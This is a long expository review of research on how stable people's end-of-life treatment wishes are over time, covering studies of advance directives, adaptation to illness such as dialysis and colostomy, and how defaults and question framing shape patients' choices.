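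The team called a path inconsistent if a person became more willing to have treatment and later less willing, or the reverse. People whose willingness changed in only one direction did not count as inconsistent. About 35% were inconsistent about accepting burdensome treatment to avoid death, 48% about risking physical disability and 49% about risking cognitive disability. Inconsistent paths were more common among people whose health varied, but they were also common among people whose health was stable.

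Slips could account for some of this. For yes-or-no answers, a 5% slip rate would make about 22% of seven-interview records look inconsistent even if nobody changed their mind. That is well below the 48% observed, and these people had at most seven interviews. This cohort gives the best evidence of any that many people's wishes fluctuate, and changes in health can't be the whole reason.

Steady totals can thus hide many individual changes. If 20 people in a group of 100 go from accepting a treatment to refusing it, and 20 others go the opposite way, the totals stay the same although 40 people have changed their minds. Readers could easily overlook this in *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, by Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, which used the National Health and Aging Trends Study, a large survey of older Americans. Stable national preferences are useful for planning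 how many hospice places a country will need, but a doctor can't use them to tell whether a particular patient still wants what she wrote down four years ago.

The Health and Retirement Study, another large American survey, follows individuals. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) used its data on 5,646 older people who reported in two rounds whether they had asked to limit treatment in a living will. Over eight years, 700 of them (12%) changed their answer. This is far below the rates from Singapore, but the question was about the contents of a document. Many people who change their minds never rewrite the form, and this study would count them as stable.

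### Asking people whether they have changed

The highest figures for stability come from the Netherlands. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed people with advance directives for six years. They recruited 4,463 members of Right to Die-NL, which campaigns for a self-chosen end of life, and 1,263 members of a Christian patients' association whose directive rules out both futile treatment and actively ending life. Members received a questionnaire every 18 months. In each round that covered the subject, about 97% to 98% of those who had been through a major life event, such as a change in their own health or the death of someone close, said their preferences were unchanged or had become stronger. At most 1.6% said their preferences had changed, and the rest were in doubt.

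This 97% is not comparable to the 36% of patients in Singapore who never changed. Van Wijmen and colleagues asked people who had experienced a life event whether their views about the end of life had changed. They did not ask what treatment people wanted in each round and compare the answers. Someone who had gone from refusing dialysis to accepting it could honestly say that their views had not changed, either because their general outlook was the same or because they had forgotten their earlier answer.

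Forgetting of this kind seems to be common. The Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills* reports an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus asked 401 people over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want if seriously ill, and a year later asked them to recall their wishes. About a third had changed their minds, and most of these people thought their wishes were the same as before. If Dutch directive holders are similar, the Dutch study's method could find 97% stability in a group where many specific wishes had changed. Van Wijmen and colleagues acknowledge that this method may overestimate stability somewhat and that comparing repeated answers would be more objective.

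The researchers also asked the Right to Die-NL members whether they had altered their directive or written a new one. Between 6% and 10% had done so in each 18-month period, several times the share who said their preferences had changed. Some may have been making an old statement more precise, and others may have been replacing an old form, because the association published new versions during the study.

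Directive holders are also unusual. Only about 7% of Dutch people have a directive, and they have probably thought harder about the subject than most. Auriemma and colleagues found more stable preferences among people who had taken part in advance care planning (discussing and recording their wishes for future care). That could be because planning settles people's views or because people with settled views are more inclined to plan. Murali and colleagues found no clear sign in the newer studies that planning makes the wishes of seriously ill patients more stable.

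### Two answers, years apart

Several of the better-known studies interviewed people only twice. In the Johns Hopkins Precursors Study, summarised in NEJM Clinician, 818 physicians stated their treatment preferences in 1999 and again three years later. They had graduated between 1948 and 1964, and their average age was 69. The researchers asked them to imagine having irreversible brain damage that left them unable to speak understandably or recognise anyone. In this scenario, they had no terminal illness and might live for a long time. The researchers then sorted the physicians into three groups by how much life-sustaining care they wanted.

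Physicians are useful to study because they already know what a ventilator or a feeding tube involves, so they are less likely to change their minds because they have just learned this. Sorting them into three broad groups may make their preferences look more stable than they are, since a physician can change their mind about one treatment and stay in the same group. Van Wijmen and colleagues cite the study as one of several in which people with an advance directive had more stable preferences and changes in health did not predict instability.

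In the Spanish study *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 85 people in Granada, all aged 65 or over, made decisions about treatment in six imagined illnesses. Eighteen months later, 86% had not changed their preferences. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary from an American government agency, reports less stable preferences among 50 older people interviewed twice, 5 to 16 months apart. The participants judged whether they would want to live or die in each of seven states, including coma, uncontrollable pain and deafness. For five of the seven, about 30% gave a different judgement the second time.

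Both studies had two interviews a similar time apart, so the number of interviews can't explain why their results differ. The questions might explain it, because deciding whether one would rather be dead than bedridden is harder than deciding whether to accept a treatment, and people may be further from a settled answer.

### Refusals and acceptances

An English advance decision can only refuse treatment, so it would help if refusals were more stable than requests for treatment. Auriemma and colleagues found that wishes to forgo treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it, but other results show the opposite or no difference. Pallimed reports that the most consistent people in the analysis by Fried's team were those who initially wanted treatment even in the worst circumstances, such as a 99% chance of death. Murali and colleagues cite a study of older adults with acute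 leukaemia in which patients who initially wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals. In Jabbarian and colleagues' cohort, 83% of those who first chose longer life gave the same answer a month later, compared with 78% of those who first chose comfort, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The strength of a wish may matter more than its direction, which would help explain these results. A person who would accept treatment for a 1% chance of survival will still accept it on a bad day, when their threshold has risen to 5%. Someone who would refuse it even at 90% will likewise still refuse on a good day. But a person whose threshold is near the treatment's actual chance of survival can go from yes to no after only a small change. None of these studies tested this directly, but it fits another finding that Murali and colleagues report, from a Dutch study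 of where people wanted to die. Patients with no clear preference at the start were the most likely to give a different answer later, perhaps because they had no definite preference to find.

### Whether goals last longer than treatment choices

If wishes about particular treatments are unstable, a natural response is to record broad goals instead, such as staying independent. Little research examines whether goals last longer. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 primary studies of how older people's wishes change near the end of life. Of the 48 separate measurements of preferences in these studies, 26 concerned treatments, only four concerned general goals, and five asked people to weigh quality of life against length. The participants were mostly white and living in North America or Europe, and only two studies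 set out to recruit people over 80.

Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, provide the most detailed evidence for the idea. They followed frail people in south London who had recently been acutely ill. Eighty-two people, with a median age of 84, answered the first questionnaire, and 64 completed the study. Participants rated the importance of six goals, from 0 to 4, three times over six months. The ratings were stable for 80% to 86% of people on five of the goals: better quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital. Ratings of the sixth goal, extending life, were stable for 61%.

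These percentages depend heavily on how stability was defined. Etkind and colleagues called a rating stable if it varied by no more than one point over the whole study. They also counted a goal as important if it scored 3 or 4, so a person could go from 2 ("not important") to 3 ("important") and still count as stable. Most people gave high scores to the five steadier goals, and someone who chose randomly between 3 and 4 every time would have a stable rating. The researchers also say that nearly everyone, arguably, always cares about being comfortable.

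The same people were far less consistent when asked at each interview to name the goal that mattered most to them. Of those asked more than once, 82% changed their choice at least once. The top goal changed between consecutive interviews 66% of the time, compared with the 83% expected if people picked at random from six goals. Etkind and colleagues conclude that ratings and rankings measure different things, and that people who consider several goals important struggle to put one first. The changes may reflect an incomplete ranking rather than a change of mind.

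Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between goals and preferences for particular kinds of care. Among the studies they list, at least half of the patients changed their answers in 4 of the 10 that measured only goals and in 4 of the 10 that measured only treatment preferences. These are small numbers, and the studies differ in many other ways, but they do not support the claim that goals are more stable.

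The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the review often counts choices between goals as goals. Jabbarian and colleagues describe their question about longer life or more comfort as one about treatment preferences, while Murali and colleagues class the same study as one about goals. Patients had to give up some of one to get more of the other, which is closer to naming a top goal than to rating six goals separately. The review also cites a trial with patients considering a left ventricular assist device, a pump that supports a failing heart. Patients who changed their minds about living longer or living comfortably also tended to change their minds about the device.

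The goals that remained stable in London are therefore of limited help with the decisions an advance directive is meant to settle. A doctor who knows that a patient still wants to be comfortable, independent and close to her family has little basis for deciding whether to put her on a ventilator. It would help more to know how much discomfort she would accept to live longer, but her answer to that is more likely to have changed.

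## How wishes change with illness, disability and the approach of death

Interviews at fixed intervals take place at whatever stage of illness people are in at the time. To find out how illness itself affects people's wishes, a researcher needs to interview the same people before they fall ill, soon after they fall ill and again once they have recovered.

In a study published in 2006, Peter Ditto and his colleagues interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart, asking how much they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of four imagined illnesses. During the study, 88 of these people spent more than two days in hospital, and the researchers also interviewed them about two weeks after they went home. They wanted treatment less then than they had at the annual interview before their hospital stay. By the next annual interview, several months later, their desire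 for treatment had almost returned to its earlier level. The dip was larger for resuscitation and tube feeding than for less invasive treatments.

These people's desire for treatment fell and then recovered, even though the imagined illnesses were the same all three times. If their preference had been fixed, their answers should not have changed. If they had learned on the ward what such treatments are like and changed their minds for good, their desire for treatment should have stayed low. The researchers would have seen almost no change with annual interviews alone, and would have seen people turning against treatment if they had stopped two weeks after discharge.

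*Older patients and intensive care* (Rosada, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026) cites individual figures from the study. Of those who had wanted treatment before their hospital stay, 43% refused it just afterwards and later wanted it again, while 87% of those who had refused it continued to refuse. Rosada and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals are more stable than acceptances. They may be right, but an event that pushes people towards refusal can only change the answers of those who start by accepting. A fairer test would also include an event that makes people more inclined to want treatment.

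The dip has at least two possible explanations. People who have just left hospital may answer differently because they feel weak and low, or because they vividly remember what treatment involves and only gradually forget. The answer at two weeks is the least trustworthy of the three under the first explanation, but the best informed under the second. The averages fit both equally well. The extra interview also lacks a comparison group, because only people who had been in hospital were given it.

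Rosada and colleagues' own data give some support to the first explanation. They asked 161 patients on a geriatric ward, with an average age of 82, about five life-sustaining measures. Emotional distress predicted refusal more strongly than medical burden or disability did. Distress one standard deviation higher went with 67% lower odds of accepting a measure, which is the difference between a 75% chance of accepting and a chance of about 50%. But they interviewed each patient only once, so the distressed patients may always have been inclined to refuse. The researchers suggest asking patients again after treating their distress.

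Some effects of a hospital stay may last. In *Finding a ‘new normal’ following acute illness*, an 89-year-old woman says her collapse and time in hospital made her afraid of being at home alone, which had hardly worried her before. In interviews with frail people in London, Etkind and colleagues found that bad experiences in hospital tended to strengthen their wish to stay out of hospital.

### The will to live, twice a day

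In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) measured change over much shorter periods. Of 585 cancer patients admitted to palliative care, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to. They rated their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day for the rest of their stay.

The median change in patients' ratings of their will to live was under 10 millimetres, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours, 36 over a day, 49 over a week and 68 over 30 days. Chochinov and colleagues conclude that the will to live fluctuates substantially in dying patients.

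The largest change is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of ratings. The average stay was 22 days, according to Psychiatric News, which allows about 43 changes between consecutive half-days. If those changes follow a bell curve and their median size is 9 millimetres, the largest of the 43 will average about 33 millimetres. Ordinary wavering, or imprecise marking of the line, could then produce the 12-hour figure without any crisis. If the median was only 4 millimetres, the largest change would average about 15 millimetres, and some patients must have had much worse half-days than usual. Either way, a doctor who asks only once could catch a patient at an unusually low point.

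A later analysis of the same patients covered their whole stay. Psychiatric News reports that the will to live stayed high in 58% of patients, moderate in 11% and low in 3%, while 18% lost it and 10% gained it. So for more than a quarter the change lasted, at least for the time they had left, while most patients fluctuated around a fairly steady level.

Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being best predicted the will to live. According to Carver's 1999 commentary, *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*, anxiety and depression mattered early on, and breathlessness replaced them as death approached. This is plausible, but the researchers measured time from admission and analysed separate points up to four weeks later. Many patients had died or left by then, so the later analyses describe a different group as well as a later stage. PsychiatryOnline's *Psychological Factors Outweigh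 Physical in Patients' Will to Live* (2005) reports on another study led by Chochinov, in which hopelessness, loss of dignity and fear of burdening others were the main factors linked to losing the will to live.

The will to live is also different from a wish for treatment, since someone can badly want to live and still refuse a ventilator. Evidence on treatment wishes near death is mixed. *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* notes some evidence that people choose more aggressive treatment as death nears. *Charting the future*, a study of the medical records of people with Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, seems to show the opposite. In nursing-home records, the share of people who preferred not to go into hospital rose from 53% a year before death to 87% in the last six weeks.

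Part of that rise came from entries marked "unknown" falling from 23% to 6%. Among the records that stated a preference, the share against admission still rose from about 69% to 93%. But hospital records for people with the same disorders hardly changed, with about half in favour of admission at both points. The records may therefore depend as much on where patients live and who writes down their wishes as on the approach of death.

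### Chemotherapy for a one per cent chance

Another way to study the effect of illness is to compare people who have a condition with people who imagine having it. In 1990 a London team led by Slevin asked 100 people newly diagnosed with cancer, and 100 matched people without it, how much benefit would make an intensive course of chemotherapy with severe side effects worthwhile. These are the median answers:

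| Benefit offered | Patients | Matched controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of cure | 1% | 50% |
| Extra life | 12 months | 24 to 60 months |
| Chance of relieving symptoms | 10% | 75% |

*Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports that 53% of Slevin's patients would accept treatment for a 1% chance of cure, compared with 19% of the controls, 20% of the oncologists and 12.5% of the general practitioners. Slevin's team did not interview anyone both before and after diagnosis, so the difference does not establish that a diagnosis makes people want treatment they would once have refused. All the patients had come to a hospital unit that was considering them for chemotherapy, and people strongly opposed to it may never have gone there. Half the patients answered again three months after starting treatment, and their answers had not changed significantly.

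Another possible explanation is that some patients are endorsing a decision already made, or expressing trust in the doctor who made it. *Patients' preferences for adjuvant chemotherapy in early-stage breast cancer* found that almost 40% of patients having chemotherapy said they would accept it even if it had no clinical benefit, compared with 8% of patients who were not eligible for it. Both groups had cancer, so that can't explain the difference. The researchers asked after the treatment decision, and they think specialists had probably recommended chemotherapy more strongly to those who received it.

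Other cancer patients were less eager for treatment. *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (1998) describes interviews with 81 people who had already had chemotherapy. Only 22% would choose it over supportive care for three more months of life, while 68% would choose it if it substantially reduced their symptoms without extending their lives. Some would accept it for an extra week of life, and others would refuse it even for two extra years.

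This result conflicts with the London study less than it seems to. The median patient with lung cancer wanted nine extra months of life in return for severe side effects, close to the 12 months in London. The most extreme London answers were about a chance of cure, which the lung cancer interviews didn't offer. The melanoma figures fit this too. Only 24% of patients accepted a treatment with side effects when it offered a 1% chance of living longer rather than of being cured, compared with 10% of healthy people and 7% of physicians.

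Age and family circumstances can evidently matter as much as being ill, so the hope of a cure does not account for every difference. *Assessing patients' needs and preferences in the management of advanced colorectal cancer* cites a 1995 survey in which cancer patients demanded a higher chance of cure than doctors and nurses did. Patients under 40 would accept a 7% chance, but women as a group wanted 50% and men 25%.

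### Dialysis, imagined and lived

In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested whether healthy people misjudge what a chronic illness is like. They studied 49 people with kidney failure who had their blood filtered by a machine three times a week, each matched with a healthy person of the same race and sex and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments. At each beep, they rated the mood they had been in just before it, from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant).

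| Mood | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Dialysis patients, measured | 0.70 |
| Healthy people, measured | 0.83 |
| Healthy people, imagining dialysis | −0.38 |
| Dialysis patients, imagining they had never been ill | 1.16 |

The difference between the two measured moods was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.23. On average, healthy people expected that they would be unhappy as patients, but the patients were happy. The patients made a similar mistake in thinking they would have been much happier if they had never been ill, since the healthy people were hardly happier than they were.

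Riis and colleagues attribute the patients' good mood to adaptation, in which feelings move back towards their usual level after circumstances change. The patients had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years. The researchers asked most of the healthy people to imagine at least a year of dialysis, which gave them a cue to consider getting used to it, but they still expected to be miserable.

Projection bias is one possible reason. It is the tendency to assume that one's future preferences will resemble one's present ones, and a simple formula captures it:

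predicted feeling = α × (how it would feel to me now) + (1 − α) × (how it will feel to me then)

A person with an α of 0 predicts accurately, and one with an α of 1 ignores adaptation altogether. Suppose dialysis would feel like −1 (a figure invented for this example) to someone who had to start today, and like 0.70 once they had adapted. An α of about 0.64 would then produce the healthy people's forecast of −0.38. The same bias could deepen the dip after a hospital stay, if people who feel exhausted assume they would feel just as exhausted in any future illness.

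A second explanation is the focusing illusion. Someone asked to imagine dialysis thinks about the machine, the diet and the lost afternoons, and forgets that they would still see friends and watch television. Riis and colleagues mention this explanation but cite two studies that make it less plausible as the reason the healthy and the ill disagree. The two explanations would call for different remedies, because reminding people of what would stay the same should correct a focusing illusion but may not help someone who can't imagine minding the machine less.

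If a person refuses dialysis only because they expect to be miserable, a better forecast could change their decision without changing their values, as in Jeffrey's model. Adaptation may also change what people care about, as when someone who can no longer travel stops wanting to. A week of mood ratings can't distinguish these two cases. Riis and colleagues add that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, which illness may damage without lowering their mood. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, distinguish between the utility that guides people's decisions and the utility they experience. The distinction alone doesn't settle which should count for more.

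In a study reported in The Hospitalist's *Uncertain Prognosis* (2006), patients became more likely with each month of participation to rate a treatment as acceptable even if it would leave them with a mild or severe disability. Patients with living wills were more likely to prefer death to disability, but their preferences could change too.

### People who have been on both sides

People who have recovered from a condition know life both with and without it, so it seems sensible to ask them about it. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Surgeons had since reversed the colostomy in 100 of the 195.

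Smith and colleagues used a time trade-off, which asks how many years in good health would be as good as a longer life with the condition. If someone regards eight healthy years as equal to ten with a colostomy, its utility for that person is 8/10, or 0.8. Former patients gave much lower values than current patients did, and about the same values as the public. The researchers suggest that former patients relied on a theory of how the colostomy must have affected them rather than on accurate memories. Patients who hated the bag most may also have been the most eager to get rid of it, which would lower the former patients' average even if their memories were accurate.

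The prospect of recovery can hinder adaptation. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 people after a colostomy or a similar operation, 41 of whom expected that surgeons could reverse it. Over six months, life satisfaction on a seven-point scale rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among those with a permanent opening and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those whose operation was thought reversible. The fall was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two trends was. Only 33 people gave usable ratings at both the start and the end, though analysing them alone gave much the same result. Time spent with a disability is therefore not enough to predict how someone will feel about it.

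People who have just become disabled can also overestimate how much they will adapt. In *After Adversity Strikes* (2011), Peeters, Smith and colleagues surveyed 37 people about six weeks after an amputation and again about three months later. Their average well-being score was 56 in the first survey. They expected it to rise to 63, but it was still 56 in the second. In another study, people with new colostomies expected their well-being to rise by ten points in a month, and it rose by about four. Much of the amputees' adaptation may have happened before the first survey. Even so, the results count against the idea that people always underestimate how well they will cope, so a doctor who corrected every gloomy forecast upwards would sometimes be wrong.

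### Different scales and missing patients

A patient who calls a day "very pleasant" may have lower standards than a healthy person who uses the same words. If so, comparing their ratings mostly shows how they use the scale, rather than how they feel. *It must be awful for them* reports that raters' own health affects how they distinguish between more and less severe conditions.

Riis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it. In earlier work, the gap between patients and others grew when the scale had well-defined points. It should have shrunk if vague wording was the cause. The time trade-off also avoids words like "pleasant" by asking people to give up years, and current colostomy patients still gave higher values than former ones. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* that people in pain gave pain lower utility than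 people without it. If patients rated everything generously, they should have rated pain generously too. The result also suggests that adaptation has limits.

Missing patients are a harder problem. Only 35% of the eligible dialysis patients agreed to take part in Riis's study. The researchers gave a short questionnaire to many of those who declined, and these patients' average mood was 0.74, almost the same as the participants' 0.70. Patients who dropped out averaged 0.69. But these checks could not include people who had already died or stopped dialysis. Rosada and colleagues cite a study of 240 dialysis patients in which those with more symptoms of depression were more likely to stop treatment later. The least happy patients may therefore stop dialysis or die before anyone can survey them.

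If the missing patients would have felt "very unpleasant" at every beep, they would need to make up roughly 40% of all patients, missing and surveyed, to bring the average down from 0.70 to the −0.38 that healthy people predicted. If they averaged −1, they would need to make up roughly 64%. Selection seems unlikely to be large enough to explain the whole error, but a smaller amount could easily hide a real difference in mood between patients and healthy people.

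For advance directives, the gap in the evidence is worse. About half the patients Rosada's team screened could not understand the questions well enough to take part. Directives matter most for these patients, and surveys of people who can still answer may poorly reflect how they feel.

### Forgetting the earlier wish

If wishes change with illness, telling people to update their directive when they change their mind is a safeguard only if they notice the change. In Ditto's experiment with Elizabeth Loftus, most of the people whose wishes changed did not notice.

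*Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* offers a likely mechanism. When people try to recall how they once expected to feel, they start from how they feel now, so they remember a forecast too close to their current feelings. Someone trying to remember last year's answer about a ventilator may likewise start from today's answer. Memory can also exaggerate change. The colostomy patients in Peeters's study recalled their well-being rising by about nine points over their first month, roughly twice the real increase. They had expected to improve a lot, and may have remembered what they expected.

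People also often misjudge whether their wishes will last. In Etkind's interviews, some expected their preferences to stay the same but then gave different answers in the questionnaires, while others expected their preferences to change and they did not. A directive with the instruction "review this if your wishes change" therefore relies on people noticing changes they often miss.

Seeing the original answer can help, since people in the research on forecasts learned more from their mistakes when researchers reminded them of what they had predicted. But a patient who sees the old directive first may simply agree with it, so a doctor could ask the questions afresh before bringing out the old form and discussing any differences. A hospital stay is a natural prompt for this conversation, but Ditto's team found the dip two weeks after discharge. A new refusal recorded then would need checking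 again some months later.

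## Experiments on how the question shapes the answer

Researchers who interview people repeatedly usually keep the wording fixed. Experimenters instead ask similar people the same question in different forms, to find out whether people had a definite preference before anyone asked.

### A box already ticked

Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, tested this with legally valid advance directives. They recruited 132 outpatients aged 50 or over who had incurable chest diseases, such as lung cancer, and no existing directive. Each patient received one of three forms at random. The first had comfort already marked as the overall goal and five life-sustaining treatments marked as refused. The second had living as long as possible marked as the goal and the same treatments marked as accepted. The third had nothing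 marked. All three listed the same options, and patients could strike out any mark they disagreed with and initial another choice.

*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) describes a larger trial that Halpern's team then ran at 20 clinics. Of the 515 seriously ill patients they randomised, 264 returned valid forms. The table covers only patients who returned a form.

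| Form | Chose comfort, 2013 | Refused feeding tube, 2013 | Refused resuscitation, 2013 | Chose comfort, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort ticked | 77% | 54% | 42% | 64% |
| Nothing ticked | 61% | 45% | 32% | 49% |
| Longer life ticked | 43% | 26% | 20% | 38% |

Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients lack deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. The trial results give a rough estimate of how many, assuming that a pre-marked cross never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice. In the first trial, 43% of patients would then have chosen comfort on any form and 23% on none, so the choice depended on the form for the remaining 34%. The same calculation gives 26% for the larger trial. Most of the other patients would have chosen the same overall goal on any of the three forms. The first estimate is shaky because the groups were small, with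 20 of 26, 20 of 33 and 15 of 35 patients choosing comfort.

After patients in the first trial had returned their forms, an investigator phoned them, explained the pre-printed crosses, read their choices back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Two of the 95 wanted to reconsider. One only named a different surrogate, and the other never sent in a new form. The patients may have been content to be guided, but they may also have been put off by needing two witnesses or a notary for a new form, or have found it awkward to tell a researcher that a cross had swayed them.

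*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) removed most of the effort of changing a preselected answer. Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers filled in a hypothetical directive with crosses already on it. Some participants were told about the purpose of the crosses only afterwards, and everyone then filled in a second form without crosses. On the first form, those told afterwards favoured comfort in 47% of their answers about specific treatments if the crosses favoured comfort, and in 30% if the crosses favoured longer life. On the second form, the figures were 47% and 36%, so about two thirds of the gap remained after the explanation and without the crosses. Other participants received the explanation before they started, and the crosses still produced a gap of about 10 points on their first form.

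It is unclear why the effect carried over. People may have repeated their first answers to be consistent, or, as Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, the crosses may have led them to think of reasons for the option already marked. Either way, the effect matters for repeated interviews, because two matching answers are weaker evidence of a settled preference if the first helped to produce the second.

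In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern says planning should take fuller account of patients' goals and values, because standard forms focus too narrowly on particular treatments. His own results give little reason to think goals are harder to sway. In the 2013 trial, the default shifted patients' choice of overall goal by 34 points, compared with 28 for feeding tubes and 22 for resuscitation. But in the study with imaginary directives, about 80% of participants chose comfort as their goal whichever boxes were ticked. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their highly educated participants had firmer views. In the 2013 trial, patients who had been to college departed from the default about as often as those who hadn't, but the researchers knew the education of only 36 patients.

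The form does not explain everything, either. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports an experiment with Chinese patients who had advanced cancer. A comfort default raised the share choosing comfort from 16% to 33%, still well below the 61% of Pennsylvania patients who chose it when no option was ticked in advance. The two groups evidently already had different attitudes, even if many patients in both were open to suggestion.

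### From the form to the ward

The larger trial also followed the patients for a median of 18 months. The main outcome was the number of days they spent alive and out of hospital. The median was 554 days for patients who received the comfort form, 486 for the form with nothing ticked and 550 for the form that favoured longer life. The trial was designed to check that neither default reduced this number, and neither did. The groups also did not differ in quality of life, place of death, admissions to hospital or intensive care, or the cost of inpatient care.

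The trial was too weak a test to show that directives have no effect on treatment. Nearly half the patients never returned a form. Counting everyone, 34% of the comfort group and 22% of the longer-life group had chosen comfort in a directive, so the default changed what was on file for about one patient in eight. Since directives apply only to patients who have lost capacity, even a large effect on their care could be hard to detect in an average over all patients.

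In a conference poster, Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) propose another reason. They paired 1,706 participants as imaginary patients and spouses. The patients filled in a directive, with or without a comfort default, and their spouses saw it and learned about any default. Both then imagined that the patient would die without life-sustaining treatment but had something to live for, such as the birth of a granddaughter. The odds that they would override the directive were 1.3 times as high if it had come with a default. This increase over the plain form appeared only when patients had accepted the default, not when they had crossed it out.

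This fits the idea that a default sways people with weak preferences. People who would choose comfort only if it is already ticked are also likely to abandon it when given a reason to live. Participants were also less confident in choices that patients had made on the default form, and Cloughesy and colleagues think this explains the overriding. All of this was role play, so it can't show what real families do.

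### A minute's thought

If a ticked box can sway patients because they answer too quickly, more thought might help. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* (2019) describes a trial with 199 hospital patients aged 60 or over who had serious cancer, heart disease or lung disease. The researchers told one group to answer at once, on instinct, while holding a five-digit number in their heads, which makes it hard to think about anything else. The other group had to consider each case carefully for at least a minute and then explain their answer.

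| Treatment | Accepted on instinct | Accepted after thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeding tube | 42% | 44% |
| Antibiotics when terminally ill | 39% | 43% |
| Ventilator, with a 50% chance of survival | 59% | 60% |
| Tracheostomy for long-term ventilation | 37% | 41% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On a broader question about their general approach to treatment, 45% of the patients who deliberated chose low-intensity care, compared with 30% of those who did not. That difference was barely significant, and it may have come from how the options were presented. This was the only question with three options, and the interviewer always read them from least to most intensive. People who are trying to remember a number may be more inclined to choose the middle option or the last one they heard.

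The researchers also tested whether deliberation brought patients' choices closer to their values. Without any instructions about speed, patients rated conditions such as being bedbound or needing constant care as better or worse than death. A patient who considers constant care no better than death would be expected to refuse a tracheostomy that leads to it. Of the patients who gave that rating, 10% accepted the tracheostomy on instinct and 32% accepted it after thought. Choices therefore matched the ratings less well after deliberation, though the difference could be due to chance. In eight comparisons of this kind, deliberation never produced a significantly better match.

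One possible explanation is that patients already knew what they wanted and could say so at once. More than half had a living will, and they reported little uncertainty about their answers. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* treats this explanation as doubtful because defaults influenced similar patients at the same hospital. Another is that a minute alone is too little time to consider a hard question. The patients received no personal prognosis and did not discuss the question with a doctor or relative.

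Each patient answered in only one way, so individual changes in opposite directions could again have cancelled out, leaving similar totals. The estimates for each treatment are also too imprecise to rule out an effect of about 15 points. Still, thinking for a minute probably changes answers about feeding tubes less than a printed cross does.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Psychologists have found similar effects in much simpler decisions, where they can rule out more explanations. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of gambles and, separately, to state the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used this pair:

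| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 35/36 to win $4 | 1/36 to lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 to win $16 | 25/36 to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the safe gamble over the long shot but put a higher price on the long shot, so their choices and prices rank the two in opposite orders. Someone might ask $3.80 for the safe gamble and $6 for the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safe gamble.

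Grether and Plott suspected that people answered carelessly because nothing was at stake. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with some participants playing for real money. When these participants chose the safe gamble, they priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those who played for nothing. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe gamble higher, happened only 13% of the time with money at stake. If people had simply been careless, the two rates should have been closer.

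A reversal looks like a cycle, since the person seems to prefer the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe gamble, and the safe gamble to the long shot. That would expose them to a money pump. To find out if people had such preferences, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) also had them choose between each gamble and an amount of cash between the two prices. Only about a tenth of the reversals were cycles. In about two thirds, people took the cash over the long shot even though they had priced the long shot above it, so their choices were consistent with each other but not with that price. The usual explanation is that naming a sum of money draws attention to the $16 prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it.

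Something similar could happen with treatments. In the time trade-off, which researchers used to value life with a colostomy, people state how many years of life they would give up to be free of a condition, much as they might state a price in money. Their answers might therefore rank two conditions differently from a direct choice between them, and an interviewer who used only one method would miss the conflict.

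### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 students whether they would buy various goods, such as wine and a cordless keyboard, at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. They knew the digits were arbitrary, but the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Nearly all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

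Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. In another of their experiments, people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary starting figure influenced the amount they asked for, but they all asked for sensibly larger amounts when the noise was longer. An observer who saw only one person's answers would think that person knew exactly what the noise was worth to them.

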